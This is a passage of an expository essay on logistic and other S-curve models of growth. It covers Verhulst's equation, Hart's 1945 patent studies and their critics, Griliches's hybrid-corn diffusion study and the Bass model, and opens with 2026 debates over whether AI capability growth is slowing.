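# Logistic S-curve models of technological growth, from Hart's patent studies to AI progress

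## The logistic curve and what it assumes

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that describes growth that is almost exponential at first, slows as it approaches a limit, and then levels off. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s to model human population. Chemists, biologists, economists and sociologists have since fitted it to chemical reactions, bacterial growth, sales of new products and the record of inventions. The American sociologist Hornell Hart applied it to patents in 1945. People who write about technology usually say "S-curve", a looser term that also covers other curves of similar shape.

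Hardly anyone disputes that growth in artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities must end at some point, but people disagree about when it will slow and at what level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, accepts that growth must end but treats "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves) as an annoying talking point. The slogan doesn't settle either question. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a conference paper, fits a sigmoid to data from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and concludes that the moment of fastest growth has already passed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares several candidate curves and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three measures out of four. Both results come from fitting curves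 to past data, so it helps to know exactly what someone claims by fitting a logistic curve.

### The equation and a worked example

In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate that is a constant proportion of its size. The logistic curve assumes that this proportion shrinks as the quantity grows toward a limit.

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Here y is the amount at time t, dy/dt is how fast it grows, for instance in units per year, and K is the ceiling. The bracket, (1 − y/K), is the share of the ceiling still unfilled, which is close to 1 when y is tiny and zero when y reaches K. The constant r is the proportional growth rate at the start, when y is far below K. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate at any point, r·(1 − y/K), which falls in a straight line from r to zero as y rises towards K. This straight-line fall distinguishes the logistic from other S-shaped curves.

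To get from the rule to the curve, collect everything that contains y on one side:

dy / [y·(1 − y/K)] = r·dt

The fraction on the left splits into 1/y + 1/(K − y), and integrating both sides gives

ln[y/(K − y)] = r·(t − t0)

where ln is the natural logarithm and t0 is the time at which y stands at half the ceiling. Solving for y produces the usual form:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

with e the constant 2.718. Three numbers therefore fix the whole curve: K sets its height, r its steepness and t0 its position in time.

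The table uses a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a midpoint at year 10. Its last column shows how growth from the same starting value would continue if nothing slowed it.

| Year | Level y | Growth per year | Growth as % of y | ln[y/(K − y)] | Exponential from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | −5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 46% | −2.5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 25% | 0 | 99 |
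| 15 | 92 | 3.5 | 4% | 2.5 | 1,210 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 5 | 14,742 |

The exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 10% for the first five years, so early data do not reveal the ceiling. By year 10 the exponential is twice as high as the logistic, and by year 15 it is many times higher.

Growth per year peaks at year 10. This is the inflection point, which on a logistic curve always occurs at half the ceiling. Percentage growth falls from the first day and has already halved by then, though the inflection point is easy to misread as the start of the slowdown. At year 8 of the example, an observer could truthfully describe growth as speeding up, because it was nearly 10 units a year and rising, or as slowing down, because the percentage rate was 37% a year and falling.

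People also divide the curve into early growth, rapid growth and maturity, but the boundaries are a matter of choice, as Levinson showed in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026). One common convention counts rapid growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which in the example runs from about year 5.6 to year 14.4. Another rule puts the boundaries where growth speeds up or slows down fastest, at 21% and 79% of the ceiling, or about years 7.4 and 12.6. Two analysts with the same curve can therefore differ by almost two years on when "take-off" happened, only because they chose different boundaries.

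The fifth column of the table shows the logit, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the part achieved to the part remaining. It rises by 2.5 every five years. The logit of a logistic curve is a straight line when plotted against time, so anyone who knows the ceiling, K, can check by eye whether data follow the curve. The ceiling is needed to calculate the part remaining. The American statistician Joseph Berkson coined the word "logit" in 1944 in work on how organisms respond to doses. Cramer (2003) notes in *The origins and development of the logit model* that Berkson's colleagues at first derided him for it.

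### What has to hold for the curve to apply

Verhulst's teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, knew that extrapolating exponential growth leads to impossible numbers, and asked him to study the problem. Verhulst published a four-page note in 1838 and a fuller memoir in 1845, in which he named the curve "logistic" without explaining why. He acknowledged that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about how growth weakens, and chose the simplest (translated by Shulman, 1997, in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

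Verhulst's estimate of the population ceiling depended on how he modelled the slowdown in growth. He first fitted his curve to the Belgian population figures for 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a ceiling of 6.6 million. *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?*, a short historical note, puts the midpoint of that curve, its inflection point, in 1807, almost four decades before his memoir appeared. Two years after the memoir, he changed the form of the term that slows growth, and the ceiling rose to 9.5 million. Cramer puts Belgium's population in 2003 at 10.2 million, above both ceilings.

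Verhulst's work then fell into obscurity. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, arrived at the same equation without knowing of it. They reasoned that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its present size and to the "still unutilized potentialities" of support in that area. They put the ceiling for the United States at about 197 million, which the country has long since passed. In 1925 the British statistician Udny Yule credited Verhulst and revived the name "logistic".

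Anyone who fits a logistic curve adopts the assumptions in Pearl and Reed's reasoning, knowingly or not. One is that what already exists produces further growth. They compared population to a chemical reaction whose product speeds up the reaction. Settlers in an empty country have children, write to friends and attract strangers by visibly prospering. A new product can spread the same way if its owners show it to other people. If growth instead comes from outside, as when a government buys a fixed number of machines each year, this reasoning no longer justifies the equation, even if the data happen to follow an S-curve.

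The logistic equation also assumes that the ceiling, K, is constant, so the limit to growth must be fixed from the start, whether or not anyone knows what it is. This is a reasonable approximation for farmland but a strong assumption for a technology, since an invention can itself raise the limit.

Other conditions must also stay constant, because the equation fixes r as well as K. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) made this part of the theory in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, where they said that a population will keep to its curve only if there has been "no serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions. If evidence of such a change appeared, they would fit a new curve. This is honest, but it means that a forecaster can always explain a failed forecast by saying that conditions changed, and the equation cannot be used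 to predict such changes. Pearl and Reed had already conceded in 1920 that fitting a curve to data cannot, on its own, demonstrate the law behind the data.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls linearly from the start as the quantity grows. Yule pointed out, in the address that Shulman reprints, that a quantity whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising therefore cannot be following a single logistic curve. He suggested that such a population may be moving from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when a farming country starts to build industry, or that it may be a mixture of two populations on separate curves. A finding of acceleration, like Epoch AI's, would thus count against a single logistic curve but would be compatible with a series of them. The test works only on a quantity with a true zero, such as people or dollars, because percentage growth has no meaning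 on an index whose zero point is arbitrary.

### A lopsided alternative

A logistic curve is symmetrical: the approach to the ceiling mirrors the departure from zero. Yule called this a limitation that only experience could judge. The best-known S-curve without the symmetry goes back to Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who published a formula for human mortality in 1825. As a growth curve it reads

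y = K·e^(−b·e^(−ct))

where K is again the ceiling, b shifts the curve along the time axis and c sets its speed. The corresponding growth rule is dy/dt = c·y·ln(K/y). The brake now depends on the logarithm of the distance to the ceiling, and growth peaks early, at K divided by e, or about 37% of the ceiling. The long slow stretch comes afterwards.

This matters a great deal to a forecaster who believes that growth has just peaked. If it peaked at a level of 50, the ceiling is 100 on a logistic curve and about 136 on a Gompertz curve. The shape of the data may not show which curve is right. Winsor (1932), in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve to fit more widely than any other S-curve with three constants. He observed that the asymmetry of each such curve is as fixed as the symmetry of the logistic, and that a curve whose asymmetry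 can vary needs at least four constants. The botanist F. J. Richards proposed one in 1959 that contains the logistic as a special case and the Gompertz as a limiting case. The extra constant gives a closer fit to past data, but it also has to be estimated.

### Four things people fit S-curves to

The equation has the same form whatever y stands for, but anyone using it to argue about technology has to specify what y measures. Writers on technological growth fit S-curves to at least four kinds of quantity.

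Of the four quantities, the logistic curve has the most natural justification for the share of adopters, which is the proportion of people, households or firms that use a technology. This share cannot exceed 100%, although its ceiling may be well below that if some people never want the technology. The assumption that growth feeds on itself is also plausible here, because users influence non-users. Cramer gives the spread of mobile telephones as an example.

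An accumulated count, such as the total number of patents granted in a field, can never fall, and nobody knows its ceiling in advance. If the total follows a logistic curve, the number granted each year must rise to a peak when the total reaches half its ceiling, then fall towards zero. If inventors obtain the same number of patents every year, the total rises in a straight line instead of levelling off. A flattening total directly shows only that fewer patents are being granted each year. Engineers may still be improving the product in ways they do not patent.

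Technical performance covers measures such as an engine's efficiency, an aircraft's speed or an AI system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. The ceiling on a measure may come from physics, as with engine efficiency, or from the measuring instrument, since no one can score above 100% on a test. Some measures may have no known ceiling. A plateau in the measurements means that the technology has reached its limit only when the ceiling comes from physics.

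Inputs include money, researchers, electricity and computing power. Their ceilings depend on budgets, factories and investors' willingness to keep paying. These limits are real, but they are economic rather than physical, and they can move within a year.

An S-curve in one of these quantities is not evidence of an S-curve in another. Once every household in a country owns a telephone, the share of adopters can't rise any further, but the telephones may keep improving for decades. A company's spending can rise exponentially without a matching rise in what its products can do.

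Two quantities can be tightly linked and still follow curves of different shapes. For example, if an AI system's test score rises by 5 points each time its builders multiply computing power by ten, the score rises in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially. If computing power then levels off because the money has run out, the score levels off too, even though the system is nowhere near any limit of its own and would start improving again if somebody paid for more machines.

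## Hornell Hart's 1945 study of patents and social trends

Hornell Hart (1888–1967) was an American sociologist who thought that a single curve could describe most kinds of social growth. He published "Logistic Social Trends", a sixteen-page article, in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1945. Patents were one item on a list that ran from motor vehicles to the size of empires. In other articles of the 1940s he took up life expectancy, political areas and the atomic bomb, and in 1943 he had a pamphlet privately printed under the title *Can World Government Be Predicted by Mathematics?*

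The economist Joseph Spengler summarised eight of Hart's publications together in *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth* (1949), mostly without saying which result came from which. His summary therefore covers Hart's programme as a whole and does not establish which series Hart fitted in the 1945 article.

### Slowing industries and accumulating inventions

Economists already knew that an industry's growth tends to slow as it ages. In 1922 R. Prescott published an article on a "law of growth" for forecasting demand, and in 1930 Simon Kuznets published a book on long-run movements in production and prices. Arthur Burns ran a much broader test in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries* (1934), checking whether the percentage growth rate was falling in each of 142 American production series, most of them running from about 1870 to 1929. In 122 of them, it was falling faster than the growth rate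 of the American population. Pig iron was near the middle of the range. On Burns's fitted trend, its output was growing by 8.5% a year in 1875, 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895.

A logistic curve also has a falling percentage growth rate, but so do many other curves. Burns fitted a parabola to the logarithm of output, because it could describe an industry that was speeding up as well as one that was slowing down. When growth slows, this curve rises to a maximum and then falls, rather than leveling off at a ceiling as a logistic curve does. Burns warned readers not to treat the date of the maximum as a forecast. He also found that the slowdown was uneven, as every industry he checked had at least one period in which its growth rate did not fall.

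Burns argued that progress itself slows the growth of older industries. New products take customers from existing ones, and better techniques reduce the raw materials needed for the same output. American power stations used 6.4 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and only 1.68 pounds in 1929, which held back the demand for coal. He argued that total production could grow at a constant percentage rate even while most industries slowed, as long as new industries kept appearing.

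The sociologist William Ogburn had meanwhile given a reason to expect acceleration. He is best known for *Social Change* (1922), the book in which, according to the history *Sociology and Scientism*, he introduced the phrase "cultural lag". Ogburn regarded an invention as a new combination of elements that a culture already possesses. A culture with more elements can make more combinations, so the stock of inventions should grow faster as it gets larger. Hamblin, Miller and Saxton (1979), in *Modeling Use Diffusion*, express the idea as

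dx/dt = k·x

where x is the number of inventions and k is a positive constant. This is exponential growth, with no ceiling at all.

Hart accepted Ogburn's account of invention, and the two later wrote a book on technology and social change with three others. Hart also believed that particular trends level off, as Burns's industries seemed to be doing, so he needed a theory consistent with both ideas.

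### The evidence Hart assembled

According to Spengler, Hart collected more than 100 cases of growth that closely fit a logistic-type curve. They included human and animal populations, agricultural and industrial output, inventions and patents, the use of motor vehicles and schools, and the spread of particular kinds of law among American states. Hart also fitted the curve to life expectancy, speed records, income per head, the area of empires and the distance at which people could kill each other.

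In some of these cases, Hart compared the logistic with the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve whose growth peaks early, and with the normal ogive, the S-curve produced by adding up a bell curve from left to right. The logistic usually fitted best. He concluded that so many close fits were unlikely to be chance and probably expressed "some law of nature".

The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Spengler does not report how many series Hart tried and rejected, and without that figure, 100 successes are weak evidence. The comparison with the normal ogive could hardly have been decisive either. Spengler observed that the ogive usually represents data nearly as well as the logistic, and when the two curves are scaled to match as closely as possible, they never differ by much more than 1% of the ceiling. Errors in historical statistics can easily be larger than that. Fitting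 the data better than the Gompertz curve would be stronger evidence for the logistic, because the Gompertz has a visibly different shape and implies a different ceiling.

Hart's list also mixes quantities that have little in common. The share of states with a certain law cannot exceed 100%. A speed record can only rise, because a slower vehicle doesn't erase it, but an empire can shrink. The same equation may fit all of them over some period, but that would not show that the same process produced them.

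Spengler does not report which fields or years Hart's patent data covered, or whether Hart counted the patents granted each year or the running total. A good logistic fit could therefore describe either a field that has nearly stopped producing new patents or one that is still producing them at a steady rate.

Even a well-defined patent count may be a poor measure of invention. Barkev Sanders, who worked at a patent research foundation at George Washington University, raised this problem in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity* (1962), which also criticised Hart. He showed that individuals received 82% of American patents in 1901 but only 35.5% in 1957, as companies took over. An individual inventor usually had to patent an invention to sell it, while a company could often use its own inventions without a patent. The number of patents could therefore flatten even if people were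 inventing as much as before. Sanders had also calculated thousands of correlations between patents and productivity in particular industries, and they seldom exceeded 0.3 or 0.4, even with various time lags.

Sanders's broader complaint was that Hart measured technological progress and treated it as a measure of invention. One of Hart's later examples was life expectancy at birth, which by his figures rose by 1.9 years per decade between 1840 and 1910, 2.4 between 1910 and 1940, and 3.9 between 1940 and 1955. Hart calculated that if this acceleration continued, American babies born in 2000 could expect to live for about 100 years. The actual figure was about 77. Sanders pointed out that diet, hygiene and the organisation of medical care all affect how long people live, and that years may pass between a medical invention and its widespread use. A smooth curve through life expectancy combines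 all these influences, so it can't show how quickly any one of them is changing.

### The contact argument

Hart also offered a reason why growth should follow an S-curve. He assumed that anything that spreads has a maximum number of possibilities for doing so. If p is the proportion already achieved, the proportion remaining is 1 − p. New growth happens when the two come into contact, as when a telephone owner meets someone without one. Hart took the number of these productive contacts at any moment to be proportional to p(1 − p). They are rare both at first, when there are few owners, and at the end, when few people are left to persuade.

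In Spengler's worked example, p rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.9. The product p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 through 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24 to 0.25, then falls back through the same values to 0.09. These products form a hump when plotted against time, and their running total forms an S-curve.

It is only approximately a logistic curve, as Spengler acknowledged. If p rises evenly from 0 to 1, the running total is the integral of p(1 − p), which is p²/2 − p³/3. Its final value is 1/6, so the share of the final total reached at any point is

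3p² − 2p³

Because p increases linearly with time, this is a cubic function of time. The table compares it with a logistic curve that has the same midpoint and the same slope at that point.

| p (rising evenly with time) | Increment p(1 − p) | Cubic: % of final total | Logistic: % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | .09 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | .16 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| 0.3 | .21 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
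| 0.4 | .24 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 0.5 | .25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | .24 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| 0.7 | .21 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.8 | .16 | 89.6 | 85.8 |
| 0.9 | .09 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 95.3 |

Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 the curves differ by less than two percentage points, too little to detect in rough data. They differ more near the ends. The cubic starts at exactly zero and reaches 100% on a definite date, while the logistic only approaches its limits. The cubic also lacks the logistic's nearly exponential early growth. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 it almost quadruples, while the logistic grows by a factor of 1.7. The logit rises in equal steps on a logistic curve, but on the cubic it rises by 1.4 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 and by only 0.6 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.5.

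There is a logical gap behind the mismatch. The argument defines p as the share already achieved, and contacts are supposed to produce further achievements. Yet in the example p climbs by 0.1 each time regardless of how many contacts take place, and the results of those contacts pile up in a separate total. To obtain a true logistic curve, each increment has to be added back to p:

dp/dt = r·p(1 − p)

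This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Growth now depends on what previous growth has achieved, and p no longer moves in equal steps. Going from 1% to 10% takes as long as going from 10% to 55%, whereas with equal steps it would take only a fifth as long. Spengler may have dropped this feedback when he condensed Hart's reasoning, but the argument doesn't work without it.

With the feedback restored, Hart's reasoning resembles Pearl and Reed's argument about population, and it fits the spread of a product reasonably well. It also assumes that owners and non-owners mix freely, so that everyone has the same chance of meeting a non-owner, although real social circles mix less evenly.

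The contact argument is much harder to apply to patents, because an existing invention can't come into contact with one that nobody has made yet. On Ogburn's theory, which Hart shared, inventors create new inventions by combining existing ones. The argument could be adapted to this if inventors gradually used up the combinations worth making, but each new invention also becomes a part for later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows with the number of inventions. That undermines the fixed maximum on which the contact argument depends.

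### Successive surges

Hart held that human power to achieve basic purposes had grown at an accelerating rate throughout history and prehistory, with local and temporary setbacks. In a passage that Spengler quotes, he attributed this to successive S-curves, which he described as "series of logistic and Gompertz surges, having higher and higher rates of increase". Each surge levels off, but the next follows a higher curve and rises faster. Wars, depressions, discoveries and basic inventions often start, interrupt or end a surge.

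Travel speed is his clearest illustration. In Sanders's retelling, people could travel no faster than they could run until about 1700 BC, when they began to use horses. The horse remained the fastest means of travel until the steam locomotive overtook it in 1829. Locomotives kept getting faster, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the car had passed them by 1910. The aeroplane passed the car in 1921. Each machine approached its own limit while the overall record rose faster and faster, much as total production can keep growing in Burns's account while individual industries slow.

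This theory can describe almost any history of growth, which is also its weakness. It can treat any slowdown as the end of the current surge and any speedup as the start of another. To make a forecast, Hart would have needed to say when the next surge would start and how high it would go, and the equation for the current surge gives neither. He did sometimes make predictions. He thought that income per head in Europe and America was moving onto a new, higher curve in the 1930s. He also thought that air power would probably enlarge the area under a single government, as sea power had done, but the European empires broke up over the next few decades.

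Railway travel shows that a new surge may come with little warning. Hamblin and colleagues describe two separate waves of passenger traffic on American railways, and nobody could have predicted the second from the first curve. Traffic first peaked in 1916, then fell to about half that level by the early 1930s as passengers switched to cars. Then the Depression left many people unable to afford driving, and wartime shortages of petrol and tyres kept cars off the roads. Railway traffic rose to a second peak in 1944. This fits Hart's idea that crises can start a surge, but the cause was a shortage of petrol and tyres rather than an improvement in trains.

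Spengler objected that the idea of repeated surges offered "no satisfactory basis for long-run prediction". The idea also fit poorly with the logistic curve's assumption that percentage growth declines. Spengler thought Hart had overlooked that the larger something becomes relative to its surroundings, the more likely they are to hold it back and prevent another surge. Hart might have replied that inventions enlarge the surroundings, as aircraft opened the sky to passengers. The disagreement then depends on whether inventions always do so in time, which can't be determined from a record of past surges.

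Spengler's more basic criticism applied to single curves as well. He distinguished an empirical formula, which fits the observations, from a rational law, which also fits them but follows from established knowledge of the process. He considered the logistic still an empirical formula when applied to societies, because it did not rest on any known social mechanism linking one step of growth to the next, and he thought it poorly suited to long-range predictions. Hart tried to supply the mechanism with his contact argument, but fitting a curve to the final totals could not test it. Somebody would have had to observe the contacts and check that they produced growth at the assumed rate.

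He did see a use for the curve as a baseline for comparison, which can be helpful even when it is wrong. A historian could fit a logistic to many series from the same society, look for where they depart from it, and investigate what happened there.

### The dispute over airline passengers

In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), Ogburn found that an exponential curve fitted the passenger traffic of American airlines from 1930 to 1944 well. Hart replied in 1949 with a three-page note in the *American Sociological Review*. Hamblin and colleagues report that he added more recent figures and claimed that a logistic curve described the data better, but they do not reproduce his fit.

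Data from the next two decades partly support both Hart and Ogburn. Hamblin and colleagues divided annual passenger-miles into three periods of exponential growth, 1926–1930, 1931–1945 and 1946–1968, with slower growth in each successive period. Ogburn's data fell almost entirely within the second. Hart was therefore right that the growth rate of the 1930s would not last. But traffic then grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for more than twenty years, whereas on a logistic curve the rate would have kept falling.

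Hamblin and colleagues rejected both men's curves in favour of the Gompertz. They fitted it to accumulated use in 17 data sets, including airline passenger-miles from 1926 to 1967, cigarettes, cinema attendance and farm horses, and it fitted better than the logistic in every one. The median r², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was .999 for the Gompertz and .977 for the logistic. Hart had usually found the opposite ranking. The fits are close partly because the data are accumulated totals, which can never fall and which smooth out bad years, so most S-curves will follow them well.

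Their model also gives a reason for the slowdown. People imitate other users, but they also desert a product as alternatives improve, and the pull of desertion builds up with time:

dU/dt = m·e^(−ht)·U

Here U is accumulated use, m is the initial rate of imitation, and h is the rate at which desertion grows. In this form, the percentage growth rate of U depends on the date rather than on how close U is to its ceiling.

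For airlines they estimated m at 0.353 and h at 0.0266. In this model, annual use peaks at t = ln(m/h)/h, about 97 years after the starting date. If the starting date is 1926, the year of their first figures, annual air travel should have peaked in the early 2020s, and the accumulated total in 1967 was at most a few per cent of its eventual ceiling. The model fitted four decades of data almost perfectly, but nearly all of the growth it predicted, and the slowdown that would end that growth, fell after the period they had observed.

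## Why the adoption of a technology tends to follow an S-curve

S-curves in adoption have two common explanations. One is Hart's contact argument, in which people who have something pass it on to people who don't. The other, which doesn't involve contact, is that people gain different amounts from a technology, and each buys it when the price drops below what it is worth to them. The two mechanisms produce almost the same curve, but different things would speed up or stop adoption under each.

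### An S-curve without imitation

Suppose households value a new machine at $500 on average, and their valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, so about two-thirds of them value it at between $400 and $600. The price starts at $700 and falls by $50 a year. Each household buys as soon as the price reaches its own valuation, regardless of what other households do.

| Year | Price | New owners (% of households) | All owners (%) | Logistic curve (%) |
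|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | $650 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 2 | $600 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| 3 | $550 | 15.0 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| 4 | $500 | 19.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | $450 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| 6 | $400 | 15.0 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| 7 | $350 | 9.2 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| 8 | $300 | 4.4 | 97.7 | 96.8 |

The logistic curve in the last column has the same midpoint and a growth rate of 0.85 a year, and it stays within about one percentage point of the ownership figures. Sales peak in the middle years because most households' values are near the average, so a price cut from $550 to $500 adds far more buyers than one from $700 to $650. If values were spread evenly from $300 to $700, ownership would rise in a straight line.

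An analyst who has only the ownership curve therefore can't tell whether people were copying each other. A price freeze would be more informative. If the price stayed at $500, ownership in this example would stop at 50% under thresholds, but under imitation it would keep growing as owners persuaded others. Free samples would also help, because each gift would lead to further sales under imitation but add only the recipient household under thresholds.

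### Griliches on hybrid corn

The best-known study of adoption, an economics dissertation titled *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), examines why farmers in some parts of the United States adopted hybrid corn later than others. Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially bred parent lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the ordinary varieties it replaced. Its share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while farmers in parts of the South had barely started planting it by then. Part of the explanation was that no single hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s.

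Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts within them. He chose each ceiling by eye, trying different values until the logit made a roughly straight line, and then estimated the other two constants from the years when use was between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. This reduced each area's history to a start date, a speed and a ceiling. The start date is when use reached 10% of the ceiling, which he took as a sign that good hybrids were on sale in commercial quantities. The speed is the slope of the logit. An area with a slope of 1.0 goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and one with a slope of 0.5 takes eight.

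The table shows seven of his states. The last column follows from the slopes.

| State | Start date | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1935.5 | 0.79 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| North Dakota | 1939.4 | 0.43 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Tennessee | 1942.7 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Louisiana | 1944.9 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
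| Georgia | 1947.9 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The curves fitted closely, with r² between .89 and .99 in every state. Griliches advised taking these figures "with a grain of salt", because they measure the fit to the logit rather than to the original percentages and leave out the extreme years.

He then explained each of the three numbers mostly by profit. Start dates depended on the seed companies, which went first to places where corn covered a large part of the farmland and each sales trip could reach a lot of acreage. The evidence for this is mixed. Across the 132 districts, the correlation between start date and market density was only −.55, and in regressions with several explanatory variables, at most one was significant. Grouping the districts by year of entry strengthened the correlation to −.82, or −.94 without the Southeast, but averages usually correlate more tightly than individual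 cases. The history is more persuasive. Commercial sales took off in the Midwestern Corn Belt, where the customers were, even though researchers in New York and Connecticut had done the original work.

The speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so a farmer on good land gained more bushels per acre, and a farmer with more acres gained more in total. Two measures, the average yield before hybrids arrived and the average corn acreage per farm, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states and 71% of the variation in ceilings. Between districts, they accounted for only 39% of the variation in ceilings, even with a measure of capital per farm added.

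The ceilings on hybrid corn adoption clearly illustrate the threshold mechanism. Every farmer profited from switching where the average gain was high, but some would have lost money where it was low. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that use in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had settled at about 30 to 60%, because hybrids paid only on the better land or under irrigation.

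Griliches's explanation of how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn relies more on learning. Farmers doubted the new seed, and they needed fewer trials to detect a large difference in yield than a small one. Almost no Iowa farmer planted his whole acreage with hybrids the first time he tried them. People can learn from their own fields as well as from their neighbours, which gives a third explanation for the S-curve.

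Griliches chose the logistic because it was easier to fit, and called it a "summary device". He knew that the normal ogive, the curve that the threshold example produces, would have fitted about as well, and he did not claim that the good fits favoured any of these mechanisms. He later named the rising yield advantage of hybrids and the fall in their price as major driving forces, which is more consistent with the threshold account than with farmers slowly discovering a fixed gain.

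His district figures also show that combining areas makes adoption look slower. The curve for Illinois as a whole had a slope of 0.79, but seven of the nine districts he fitted had steeper slopes, the highest 1.18. The districts started at different times, so the state total rose more gradually than most of its parts. A national adoption curve can look slow for the same reason, even if each community switches quickly.

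### The sociologists' reply

Sociologists were the first to study the spread of hybrid corn. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross noted that the seed went from the end of its experimental stage to almost universal use among Iowa farmers in little more than ten years. The farmers they interviewed had typically first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly neighbours who persuaded them to try it.

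Griliches thought that such influences affected which farmers adopted first but largely cancelled out between regions. He added an index of living standards to his state-level regressions, but it had no significant explanatory power. He also claimed, provocatively, that with some ingenuity he could redefine 90% of the "sociological" variables as economic ones. He admitted that poor people in the United States so often lived on poor corn land that the effects of poverty and land quality were hard to separate.

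Brandner and Straus (1959) opened the sociologists' case in *Rural Sociology*, using hybrid sorghum to argue that farmers take up a new practice more readily when it resembles one they already know, and that this could matter more than profit. Everett Rogers and Eugene Havens argued in 1961 that farmers who had adopted hybrid corn influenced those who had not. Griliches answered both papers, and the exchange continued into 1962. According to *Adoption of agricultural technology*, a later review, the two sides agreed that many factors encourage adoption, that these factors vary from farm to farm, and that nobody understood them very well.

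Much of the disagreement arose because Griliches and the sociologists were asking different questions. Griliches explained why adoption was faster in Iowa than in Georgia. The sociologists wanted to know why one farmer in an Iowa county switched five years before another, and how the first affected the second. Average profitability in the county cannot explain either, because it is the same for both farmers. A regression on fitted slopes cannot explain them either, because each slope reduces the whole sequence of decisions to a single number.

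In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, the economic historian Richard Sutch questions whether profit explains the early adopters at all, arguing that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes adoption before 1937 to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it while in office. In his account, the droughts of 1934 and 1936 then led a second group of farmers to adopt hybrids, and better varieties caused the acceleration that followed. If he is right, different causes drove adoption at successive stages of a single smooth S-curve.

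### Machines and firms

Profit also mattered in industry. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries, including diesel locomotives. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, recounts that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Logistic curves fitted the data well. Profitability and equipment cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in the speed of adoption.

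However, the logistic shape was partly an assumption. Mansfield assumed that the share of remaining firms adopting in any period depends on how many firms have already adopted and on the profit and cost of adopting. He did not know the exact form of this relationship, so he used an approximation that left out the squared and higher terms in the share of adopters. Metcalfe points out that the curve would not be logistic without this step. Mansfield's defence was that adding a squared term did not improve the fit.

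Counting firms can also overstate how far a technology has spread. Among 30 railroads that Mansfield picked at random, more than 70% took over eight years to switch completely to diesel, and 10% took more than 14.

### The Bass model

A pure imitation model can't explain the first purchase, because at the start there is nobody to imitate. The American marketing researcher Frank Bass dealt with this in 1969 by adding a second source of buyers:

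dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, and 1 − F is the share who have not. Those who remain buy at a rate of p + qF. The term p covers influences that don't depend on other buyers, such as advertising, while qF grows with the number of people who already own the product. When p = 0, the equation is the logistic. If q = 0 instead, sales are highest on the first day and then decline, so there is no S-curve.

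Averaged over many products, p is about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. Suppose a company launches a product with these values and expects 10 million households to buy it eventually. The share that has bought after t years is

F = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

and the forecast looks like this:

| Years since launch | Households that have bought (millions) | Independent purchases per year (thousands) | Imitative purchases per year (thousands) |
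|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 274 | 296 |
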